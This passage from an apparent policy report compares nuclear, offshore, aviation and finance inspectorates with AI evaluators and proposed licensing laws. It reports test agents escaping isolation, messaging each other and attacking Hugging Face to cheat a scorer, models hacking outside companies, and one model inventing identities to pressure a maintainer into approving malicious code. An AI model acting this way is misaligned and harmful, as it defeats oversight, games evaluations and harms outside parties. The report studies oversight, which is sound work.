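|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Mostly the nuclear industry, through compulsory fees | Federal inspectors, some based at the plant | Most safety inspection reports |
| Minerals Management Service (MMS), until 2010 | Taxpayers | Federal inspectors who visited oil rigs | Penalties and accident investigations |
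| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Taxes on flying and general taxes | Federal engineers, and employees of the manufacturer | The certificate, but little of the analysis behind it |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | Plant owners, through dues | Its own staff and employees of other plants | Almost nothing |
| FINRA | Brokerage firms, mainly through fees | Its own examiners | Brokers' disciplinary records, but not examination reports |

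### Inspectors who live near the reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept its own inspectors at nuclear plants since 1978. It had about 150 of them in 2022, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. They read the control-room logs, watch tests and repairs, and hear safety complaints from employees. They usually live in the communities around the plant, so the agency discourages them from socializing with plant staff and makes them disclose any earlier relationships.

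The NRC's current manual, *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), assigns two resident inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. Each site should get at least 50 hours of inspection a year at night, at weekends or on holidays, and inspectors should avoid a predictable pattern. They check only a small sample of the plant's work and choose what looks riskiest.

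The NRC also limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant. The limit was once five years, and NRC staff thought it had helped keep inspectors objective (NRC, 1997). It later rose to seven years and is now ten. A longer posting gives an inspector more time to learn how the plant works, but also to make friends there. The NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) also requires resident inspectors at fuel factories to spend at least a week a year inspecting another site.

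Plant owners pay fees that help fund inspections, but they can't choose their inspectors or switch to a more lenient agency. The SAFE AI Act would give AI evaluators a similar position inside developers. But there are only about five frontier developers, so evaluators who rotated between them would soon run out of new places to go.

### What the inspectors at Davis-Besse missed

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a pineapple-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Acidic cooling water had leaked through a cracked tube and eaten away more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed to hold the pressure, kept the water in. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reports the NRC's preliminary estimate that the lid could have lasted another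 2 to 13 months.

The resident inspectors had seen the warning signs for years. Leakage that staff couldn't trace rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8 in 1998, then settled at 0.15 to 0.25 after a repair. Workers cleaned acid off the air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, and acid clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times. But the leak stayed below the legal limit of one gallon a minute, and the inspectors assumed that the company had the problem under control. A company official said he had shown one of them photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector didn't remember the photographs, and told GAO that he wouldn't have thought them significant anyway.

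NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* says tests had shown that this kind of leak could eat away about four inches of steel a year. Only a few other NRC staff knew about those results, and inspectors passed on only what they already considered important, so nobody connected the results with what the inspectors had seen. The task force also found that the NRC had accepted the industry's view of the cracks without checking some key assumptions, and concluded that the damage was preventable.

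The NRC inspected Davis-Besse less because it considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a "good performer". In April 2002, on the same day that it reported on the corrosion, the agency announced that the plant was still among the country's top performers, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rapid Regulator Response*. Inspectors could likewise go easy on an AI company known for caution.

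An evaluator based at an AI company would see far more than one who tests a finished model for three weeks. But access was not enough at Davis-Besse, even though the inspectors there had more than 30 years of reports about leaks corroding reactor parts. AI evaluators have no such history to help them judge which odd test results matter. They would need specialists to consult and a habit of reporting oddities that seem minor. It would be unfair to judge resident inspectors by Davis-Besse alone, because leaks that inspectors catch in time don't get long reports.

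### Why the plant stayed open

In August 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked plants like Davis-Besse to check their tubes for cracks by the end of the year, which meant shutting down. FirstEnergy, the plant's operator, wanted to wait until it refuelled in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, then agreed to let it run until mid-February.

GAO concluded that the process behind this decision "lacks credibility". The staff had used guidance written for another kind of decision and did not explain their reasons for more than a year. They underestimated the risk, and even their estimate exceeded what the agency generally accepts.

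The NRC's inspector general concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on the company (NRC, 2003). The commissioners unanimously rejected this and called most of the inspector general's findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". The staff had kept such poor records that outsiders had little evidence for judging the motive. A law that lets the Commerce Secretary clear a model after a bad evaluation should at least require the Secretary to write down the reasons.

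The public knows about this because GAO, the inspector general and the NRC's own task force each published their findings. Few private evaluators have had to face that much scrutiny.

### Fewer inspections in 2026

In March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted to scale back its reactor inspection programme. Together with other recent and proposed changes, this cuts routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The agency argues that plants have become safer since 2000 and that many inspections found very little. It is keeping two resident inspectors at each plant, but they will record fewer findings of very low significance.

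There is some reason to be suspicious of that last change. The NRC began leaving minor matters out of its inspection reports in 2000, and after that its reports on Davis-Besse did not discuss the leaks. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that plants will also take over the security drills that the NRC now leads, while the agency observes.

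The cuts follow a law that both parties supported and an executive order from President Trump. In a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, asked the NRC whether it had studied the combined effect on safety, independent oversight and public confidence. Ten days later, GAO's *Nuclear Power* called on the agency to get better at assessing its workforce needs. Even a well-established inspectorate can shrink quickly when the government's priorities change, and a new AI office would have fewer defenders.

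### The agency that sold the leases

The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and regulated their safety. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and the well caused the worst offshore oil spill in American history.

The agency was already notorious for regulatory capture. The department's inspector general found that inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted sports tickets and hunting trips from oil companies, mostly before 2007. One inspector examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job there, and reported no violations. Nobody has shown that these gifts were connected to the explosion.

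The presidential commission on the spill put more weight on money and expertise. Successive governments had wanted revenue from drilling, and the agency's leaders had no significant experience of drilling safety. The Gulf had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities. The rules had also fallen behind the technology. Shortly before the explosion, the rig's crew misread a pressure test that should have warned them that gas and oil could enter the well. Federal rules didn't require that test or explain how to do it, so even an honest inspector would have had no federal standard to check it against.

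A minister or a budget committee that wants the industry to grow can cause this kind of capture without any bribery. The Interior Department afterwards gave leasing, revenue and safety to separate offices. The AI bills, FRONTIER and SAFE, would do the reverse by relying on the Commerce Department, which also promotes American technology exports. An AI testing office could stay in the department, but its head should not be responsible for export sales.

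### The 737 MAX and the problem of borrowed expertise

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, faulty readings from a single sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave the software out of the pilots' manual.

American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to check on its behalf whether aircraft meet safety rules. At Boeing about 1,500 people did this work, supervised by an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing made its MCAS flight-control software much more powerful and extended it to low speeds, but important FAA officials did not know this when they made their decisions. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey obtained by congressional investigators, 39% of the employees doing this work said they had felt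 undue pressure.

The FAA has relied on company engineers for decades, and American air travel became very safe over the same period, so delegation itself is not the whole problem. But the agency needs enough experts of its own to decide which findings to make itself rather than delegate, and to notice when a design changes after they have assessed it. AI developers change their systems far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft. An AI office with a $15 million budget would also have to take many of a developer's test results on trust.

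The crashes also made other countries less willing to accept the FAA's judgment. They had largely relied on its approval of American aircraft, but after the second crash China, Europe and others grounded the MAX before the FAA did, and the European regulator did its own review before letting the plane fly again.

In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to individually approve the manufacturers' employees who act for it, required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems, and barred managers from interfering with those employees' work. The FAA had also taken over the final check of each new MAX. Even so, in January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because the aircraft had left the factory without the bolts that hold the panel in place. This was a manufacturing fault, and the reforms dealt mainly with design. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume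 some of the final checks, in alternate weeks.

Stein and colleagues class aviation and nuclear cybersecurity as critical risks in which public bodies are heavily involved. Their comparison describes who audits each industry but doesn't measure whether the audits work. The 737 MAX case shows that this can depend heavily on how many experts the public body has.

### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

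The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had until then largely left plant management to the owners, and INPO mostly filled that gap.

About every two years, a team from INPO and other companies' plants spends a couple of weeks at each site and grades it from 1 to 5. The visitors run reactors themselves, so they notice things that an outsider might miss. INPO keeps the grades confidential but tells the industry's chief executives, who learn in front of their peers which of them is doing badly. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a poor grade makes insurance more expensive.

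In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees explains that companies put up with this because an accident at one plant hurts all the others. After Three Mile Island, every owner, including those that had done nothing wrong, faced new rules and a frightened public. Rees regards the result as a surprising success for self-regulation. Plants did become safer, but the NRC was tightening its own rules at the same time, so it is hard to know how much INPO contributed.

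INPO also had the government behind it. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after finding that operators slept on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's board that the company's management was at fault, and the company's leaders soon left. The letter alone probably would not have made them leave if the reactors had still been earning money.

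Outsiders can't check INPO's grades. When somebody requested its reports under the Freedom of Information Act, the NRC asked INPO for its views and then withheld the reports in full as confidential commercial information, according to the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2019). In 1993 the campaign group Public Citizen compared INPO's and the NRC's assessments of 56 nuclear facilities and reported numerous disparities. The NRC reviewed its own work in response, including at Davis-Besse. Secrecy probably makes plant managers franker with INPO, and it doesn't harm acceptance as long as the public has a separate government verdict. If an AI body's grades were the only ones available, it would have to publish them.

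AI developers have some stake in each other's safety, since a catastrophe caused by one model could bring severe rules for all. But most electricity companies in 1979 had regional monopolies and lost nothing by showing a colleague from another state how they ran a reactor. If AI developers inspected each other in the same way, Google would be letting engineers from OpenAI, a direct competitor, into its laboratory. AI also has no industry-wide insurer to raise a developer's premium after a bad grade.

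The commission on the oil spill considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said the body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, as Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reported. The commission also wanted it to be separate from the industry's lobbying group, the American Petroleum Institute, but the industry set up a safety centre inside that group in 2011.

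### How FINRA disciplines brokers

FINRA oversees 630,000 individuals and the firms they work for. Its examiners visit risky firms more often than others, and the SEC inspects FINRA.

It also publishes brokers' records, so outsiders can study how well discipline works. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used them to follow American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, which includes settled complaints as well as formal penalties. Around half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who left found work at another firm within a year. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, and some firms employed an unusually large number of them.

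That looks weak for a regulator that can bar people from the industry. But the study can't show whether a government agency would have done better, and the SEC's own record is mixed. Both bodies examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage over the years, and neither uncovered his Ponzi scheme, which was the largest in history.

FINRA has since gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". According to Fortune (2026), it labeled no firms in the first year, while SLCG, a consultancy, counted at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding fault. The rules give a firm one chance to avoid the label by cutting staff, which may partly explain why FINRA labeled none.

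Cheated customers complain, and FINRA can count the complaints against each broker. An AI body would have no such stream of complaints to show which developers it had missed.

### Arguments about self-regulation on the right and the left

Conservatives disagree about bodies like FINRA. Some want to abolish them, calling them an "administrative state inside the administrative state" that uses government power without answering to voters. Morgan thinks FINRA is unconstitutional in any case. The Cato Institute prefers several small evaluation bodies and suggests that they audit one another and publish how well they perform. That would help expose a lenient one, although Cato admits that developers might still look for the body with the weakest rules.

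Joseph Hoefer, who works for a lobbying firm, makes the conservative case in favour in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). Besides the advantages in hiring and funding that Thomas describes, Hoefer argues that national rules would spare companies a different law in every state. To prevent capture, he proposes that developers have no control over which models the rules cover, and that a federal supervisor be able to reject or rewrite the rules. He also wants any compulsory scheme to expire after five years unless Congress renews it. An expiry date would force lawmakers to look at the results, but it would also give developers a regular chance to lobby for a weaker scheme.

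Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, argued from the left in a September 2026 paper for the Roosevelt Institute that self-regulation must not replace public oversight. INPO's history supports his argument, because Peach Bottom changed its management only after the NRC had shut it down. Steele and Hoefer want different amounts of regulation, but both would keep the government in charge. The authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have no government supervisor, so it would not meet the standard that either sets.

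## How AI evaluators have fared under pressure so far

AI evaluators have a much shorter record than nuclear inspectors or FINRA's examiners, and most of it dates from 2026. That year a developer cut most of the best evidence from an evaluator's report, critics attacked evaluators over their personal ties, the White House brought the federal testing office closer to itself, and Anthropic withheld a model from Britain's testing institute. Tests can also mismeasure a model no matter who runs them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that measurement is getting harder.

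### An evaluator that takes no fees

METR, a nonprofit in California, has probably published more inside examinations of frontier developers than any other private evaluator. It studies whether developers might lose control of AI agents, which are models that carry out long computer tasks on their own. METR has never accepted money from AI companies, and it turns down donations from employees of frontier developers. Its donors include the Pew and Packard charities, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government evaluator. According to METR's *Updates*, donors committed around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

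METR does accept free use of the companies' models. It used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits in one investigation last summer. Credits are a weaker inducement than a fee because METR can't pay salaries with them, but without them METR would have had to find the money elsewhere or do less analysis.

Federal licensing could make it harder for METR to keep working without developers' fees, because developers would normally pay their licensed evaluators. METR could perhaps do the work for free, but its donors would then be paying for evaluations that the law requires of some of the world's richest companies. If METR stayed out of the scheme, developers would hire evaluators that depend on fees.

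### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills by having tens of thousands of agents try to break into practice software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked in order to cheat it.

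Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, first to clear up questions about the data and then to give them a fuller set. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. That was too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents they called "often-unreliable". They published their report on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack.

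OpenAI set the investigation's scope, including the dates it covered. The scope left out earlier incidents during training, the company's own inquiry and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only thirty word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version it received. METR could disclose that redactions had been made, and said it had noted all the important ones.

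The clearest evidence of pressure is in one of the report's footnotes. METR wrote that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that it knew a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although it stood by its substantive conclusions. METR and every other evaluator could lose access, even though no fee was at stake.

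A law like FRONTIER would relieve much of that pressure, because a developer that disliked one report could not shut out every evaluator, though it could still choose a different one next time. The scope would probably be wider too, since a licensed evaluator has to judge whether the developer's fixes are adequate. The licence would determine which evaluators get access, but these gains come from making access compulsory, which Congress could do without licensing anyone.

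It is harder to say whether a licensed evaluator would have prevented the attack. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a check before public launch would have missed it, but FRONTIER's assessments would cover internal models. In October, staff from METR and Redwood reported that a three-week exercise at OpenAI had found new weaknesses in how the company monitored its internal agents. This suggests that an earlier inspection might have found some of them, although these testers already knew that something had gone badly wrong.

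Anthropic later confirmed that its own models had hacked into other companies three times (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked whether Anthropic or the security firm Irregular had noticed unusual network traffic in the test environments, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reading the logs. Anthropic's first reply had not answered the question about unusual activity. If an outside evaluator helps run a test that goes wrong, somebody else has to investigate, and in this case METR was due to do so. The July FRONTIER text would not guarantee such a second investigation.

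### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models and has invited METR to review several of them. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence. Anthropic kept working with METR and gave it more access, which suggests that the company was not simply looking for the most lenient evaluator.

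In August METR began a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of better AI. This matters for safety because a model that helps build its successor leaves outsiders less time to notice a problem. The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over eleven weeks they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. In October Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for METR, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and a place to work.

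Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the earlier rate. An index that combines many test scores gave 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Readers can't check much of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to say where a redaction mattered.

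Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since a good account of how to speed up AI research would be very valuable to a competitor, and spreading it could add to the danger METR was studying. But the same redactions would also suit a company with something to hide, and an outsider can't tell which motive is behind them.

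METR's other work suggests that commercial secrecy was the main reason. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of agents that four developers use internally, had no important redactions beyond those it describes. The Hugging Face report had none either, although it was far more embarrassing for the company concerned.

| METR's work in 2026 | Companies | What the companies kept from readers |
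|---|---|---|
| Pilot study of risks from internal agents | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Nothing important beyond what the report notes |
| Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI | Most of the word-for-word reasoning, and some figures |
| Study of research acceleration | Anthropic | Most of the best evidence |

Midway through the acceleration study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion. Cancelling a check is worse for the public than redacting one, because METR can't report even a conclusion without the supporting evidence.

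### What the August report left out

METR also compared two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version expressed less certainty, giving a best estimate of just under two but adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

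The public sentence may have been literally true, but it understated the acceleration and hid the company's doubts. METR found this by comparing what the company published with what it had written privately, as an auditor would. Testing the public model would not have revealed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

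Under the July FRONTIER text, the Under Secretary would have received the full report when Anthropic did, so at least one outsider could have examined the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to subpoena it instead. Under the bill, the public would probably still have seen much the same document, although Anthropic would have had to justify its redactions.

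Anthropic would also have found it harder to call off the check on computing power, since it could not lawfully refuse its evaluator timely access to records. This assumes that computing power falls within an assessment of catastrophic risk, which the Under Secretary's rules would have to settle. The correction to the August report took about three months, and a licensed evaluator that reported every six months could have taken longer.

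### Spouses and former colleagues

The authorship of the Hugging Face report also drew attention. Curi reported in September that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had finished and that METR takes no funding from frontier developers. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR. During the acceleration study, a member of METR's team disclosed having received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

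These links are hard to avoid in such a small field. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Christiano, later led safety work at the federal testing office. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. Those people do have the expertise, but expertise didn't stop some of the forensic psychologists in Murrie and colleagues' study from favouring the side they believed had hired them.

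Critics accuse METR of being too close to the AI companies, which would tend to make it lenient, and too close to effective altruism, which would tend to make it alarmist. The acceleration study gives some evidence against the charge of alarmism. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and one of its researchers had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Because the team found more than it expected, it is less likely to have gone looking for that result. But the report's most important evidence is secret, so anyone who already suspects METR of alarmism has little reason to accept its judgement.

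A licence could help with family and employment ties. The SEC's independence rules normally prevent an accountant from auditing a company if the accountant's spouse sits on its board, and the Under Secretary could adopt a similar rule. It would not have affected the Hugging Face investigation if, as METR says, Christiano joined the board afterwards, but it could keep the same investigator off the next assessment of OpenAI. The Under Secretary could also set a waiting period for people who move between AI developers and evaluators, though a long one would exclude many of the best candidates.

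Effective altruism is a set of beliefs and friendships more than a financial interest, and a licensor has no good way to measure it. A licensor appointed by a hostile administration might still treat it as a lack of independence. Some White House officials already regard existing safety groups as too closely tied to the leading companies. Licensing could therefore exclude METR, and people who trust METR would then have less confidence in the remaining evaluators.

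For now, the developer decides who counts as independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. It names the consultancy Accenture as one of Anthropic's evaluators, alongside METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio. Accenture has been a business partner of Anthropic since December 2025 and helps clients use Anthropic's models. It is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it benefits when those models have a good reputation. Under FRONTIER, a federal official would decide whether that interest was acceptable. This is one of the few cases where the licence, and not just a right of access, could have changed who did the evaluations.

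### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a joint body for AI developers, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes guidance on testing for dangerous abilities and writing safety frameworks, and it helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside research. In 2025 its members agreed to tell one another about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities they discover.

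This work may well have improved the companies' own tests. But the Forum's publications have mainly dealt with methods and shared definitions, not with whether a particular member's model is safe, so its record is weak evidence of how it would treat a member whose model failed a safety test.

The White House would like the industry to go further. An official told Curi that the top companies need to reach a consensus on what they want because "they haven't agreed on anything". A federal licence would do little to change the Forum, which does not evaluate anyone. But licensed evaluators might well borrow its methods, in which case the companies being assessed would have helped write the tests.

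### The federal testing office

The federal office has had trouble keeping a director and has changed its name twice. It was the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then CAISI, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. A new director lost the job within days in April, and a replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the office's parent institute has been filling in.

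These details come from *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. It puts the office's annual budget at $10 million, while Trahan's office put it at $15 million in June. METR's donors committed seven times the lower figure in six months, although METR may spread that money over several years.

CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. In 2025 it published an evaluation critical of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. That evaluation may have been accurate, but it suited an administration competing with China. A published report on a powerful American company would be a better test of the office's independence.

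In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, described a plan to move three of the testing agency's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, head of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the agency. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

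Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the office's findings to please technology companies. Others expect the White House connection to bring the office more prominence and perhaps more money. Both reports rely on unnamed officials, and neither describes a case in which the White House changed a result. As long as the office publishes nothing, outsiders would be unlikely to learn of such a change.

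Private evaluators don't work for the Commerce Secretary, so nobody could move their staff to the White House. Under FRONTIER, the public would also see redacted copies of their regular reports. But the official who licenses them would work in the same department as CAISSI, and the White House could bring that official closer to the president in the same way. Licensing would therefore put some distance between the president and the evaluators, but much less between the president and the official who decides whether they can stay in business.

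### Secret rules and individual decisions

In early August the White House talked to several companies about its framework for reviewing frontier models and decided not to publish it. Forlini reported that only companies that may take part would see the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. In September, organisations from both the left and the right asked for the framework's release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

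By then the administration had already intervened in several releases:

| Date in 2026 | Developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic | The Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which in effect took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security |
| 26 June | OpenAI | At the government's request, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners |
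| 8–9 July | OpenAI | The administration approved a broad launch, and OpenAI went ahead |
| 21 July | Google | Google announced that the government had received 3.5 Flash Cyber before its release |

Each of these decisions may have been sensible. In its critique *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the left-leaning Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but points out that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and had tried to label the company a supply chain risk. Without a published standard or test result, people can't tell whether the government acted because the model was dangerous or because it disliked the company. The think tank also warns that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other.

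A licensed evaluator's report would mainly have helped the public judge whether the government's decision was justified, by giving them findings to compare with it. If the evaluator had found Anthropic's safeguards adequate, the department would have faced harder questions about its order. The order might not have changed, though, because the department used export controls, and the July FRONTIER text would not take that power away.

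### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has about eight times CAISI's budget. Miles Brundage, who led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, thinks AISI also has more overall capacity. In 2024 the American and British offices published joint reports on their tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI still publishes research and some test results.

| | CAISSI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
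| Yearly budget | $10 million | About eight times as much |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Voluntary |
| Publication | Has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems | Publishes research and some test results |
| Place in government | Part of the Commerce Department; staff asked to report to the White House, according to former officials | Part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |

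Neither office has much legal independence. British ministers control AISI's budget and could replace its leaders or change its priorities, as American officials have done with CAISI. AISI has more money and staff than CAISI and is more open, but a future British government could reverse all of this. AISI's funding for METR also means that the two are not completely separate, which would matter if one had to check the other's work.

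A large budget didn't guarantee AISI access to models. In September Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute's pre-release tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra days earlier. ITPro could not confirm Anthropic's reasons, but its article *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. Brundage called the decision a "worrying precedent". The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory.

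The American government can also obstruct evaluators. Britain lobbied for an exemption from the Commerce Department's June order, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, The Next Web reported. A country that doesn't host the developers can fund excellent evaluators and still have no models for them to test.

Government testers can also lose control of a test. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos 5 model, during an AISI test, invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. AISI's investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. A licensor could require private evaluators to meet safety standards for their tests, but Congress would have to set standards for government evaluators separately.

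American licensing would not have helped Britain's AISI in September. Under the July FRONTIER text, Anthropic would have had to open its records and systems to a licensed evaluator, though not necessarily before releasing the model. But Anthropic could have chosen the evaluator and still turned AISI away.

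## Whom Americans trust to check AI, by party

Majorities in both parties want somebody other than the developers to check AI. The parties disagree about whether to trust the federal government to do it, and their positions have reversed since Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. This matters for licensing because people would have to trust both the private evaluator and the official who approved it.

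### Independent experts are the most popular choice

In spring 2025, Gallup asked Americans who should test AI systems for safety before release. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company itself. Some people chose more than one. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American leadership in technology.

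Two polls by groups with a political interest found that people trusted independent experts most. Navigator Research, a Democratic-aligned pollster, asked people in early October to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 48% picked independent experts outside both government and the AI industry, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies. Fathom (2025), which campaigns for licensed evaluators, found that 56% trusted independent experts to govern AI, with consistent support across party lines. In the same poll, 50% trusted tech companies and 35% the federal government.

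So experts come first in all three polls, but the order of government and companies depends on who asks and how.

"Independent expert" is also a flattering description because it assumes the evaluator is independent and competent, which is what people argue about in practice. A licensed evaluator under the July FRONTIER text might not fit Navigator's wording, since a developer would hire it and a political appointee would license it. These polls show that people like the idea of an independent evaluator, but not whether they would accept a particular firm as one.

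The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, about a week after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% wanted independent third parties to review the most powerful systems before deployment. But when asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge if a model was safe, 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic.

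### Trust in the government changes with the president

The clearest evidence of a partisan reversal comes from two Pew Research Center surveys, one under President Biden and one under President Trump. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) counts people who lean towards a party as members of it.

| Little or no confidence in... | Year | Republicans | Democrats | All adults |
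|---|---|---|---|---|
| the US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70% | 54% | 62% |
| | 2026 | 61% | 74% | 67% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 53% | 65% | 59% |

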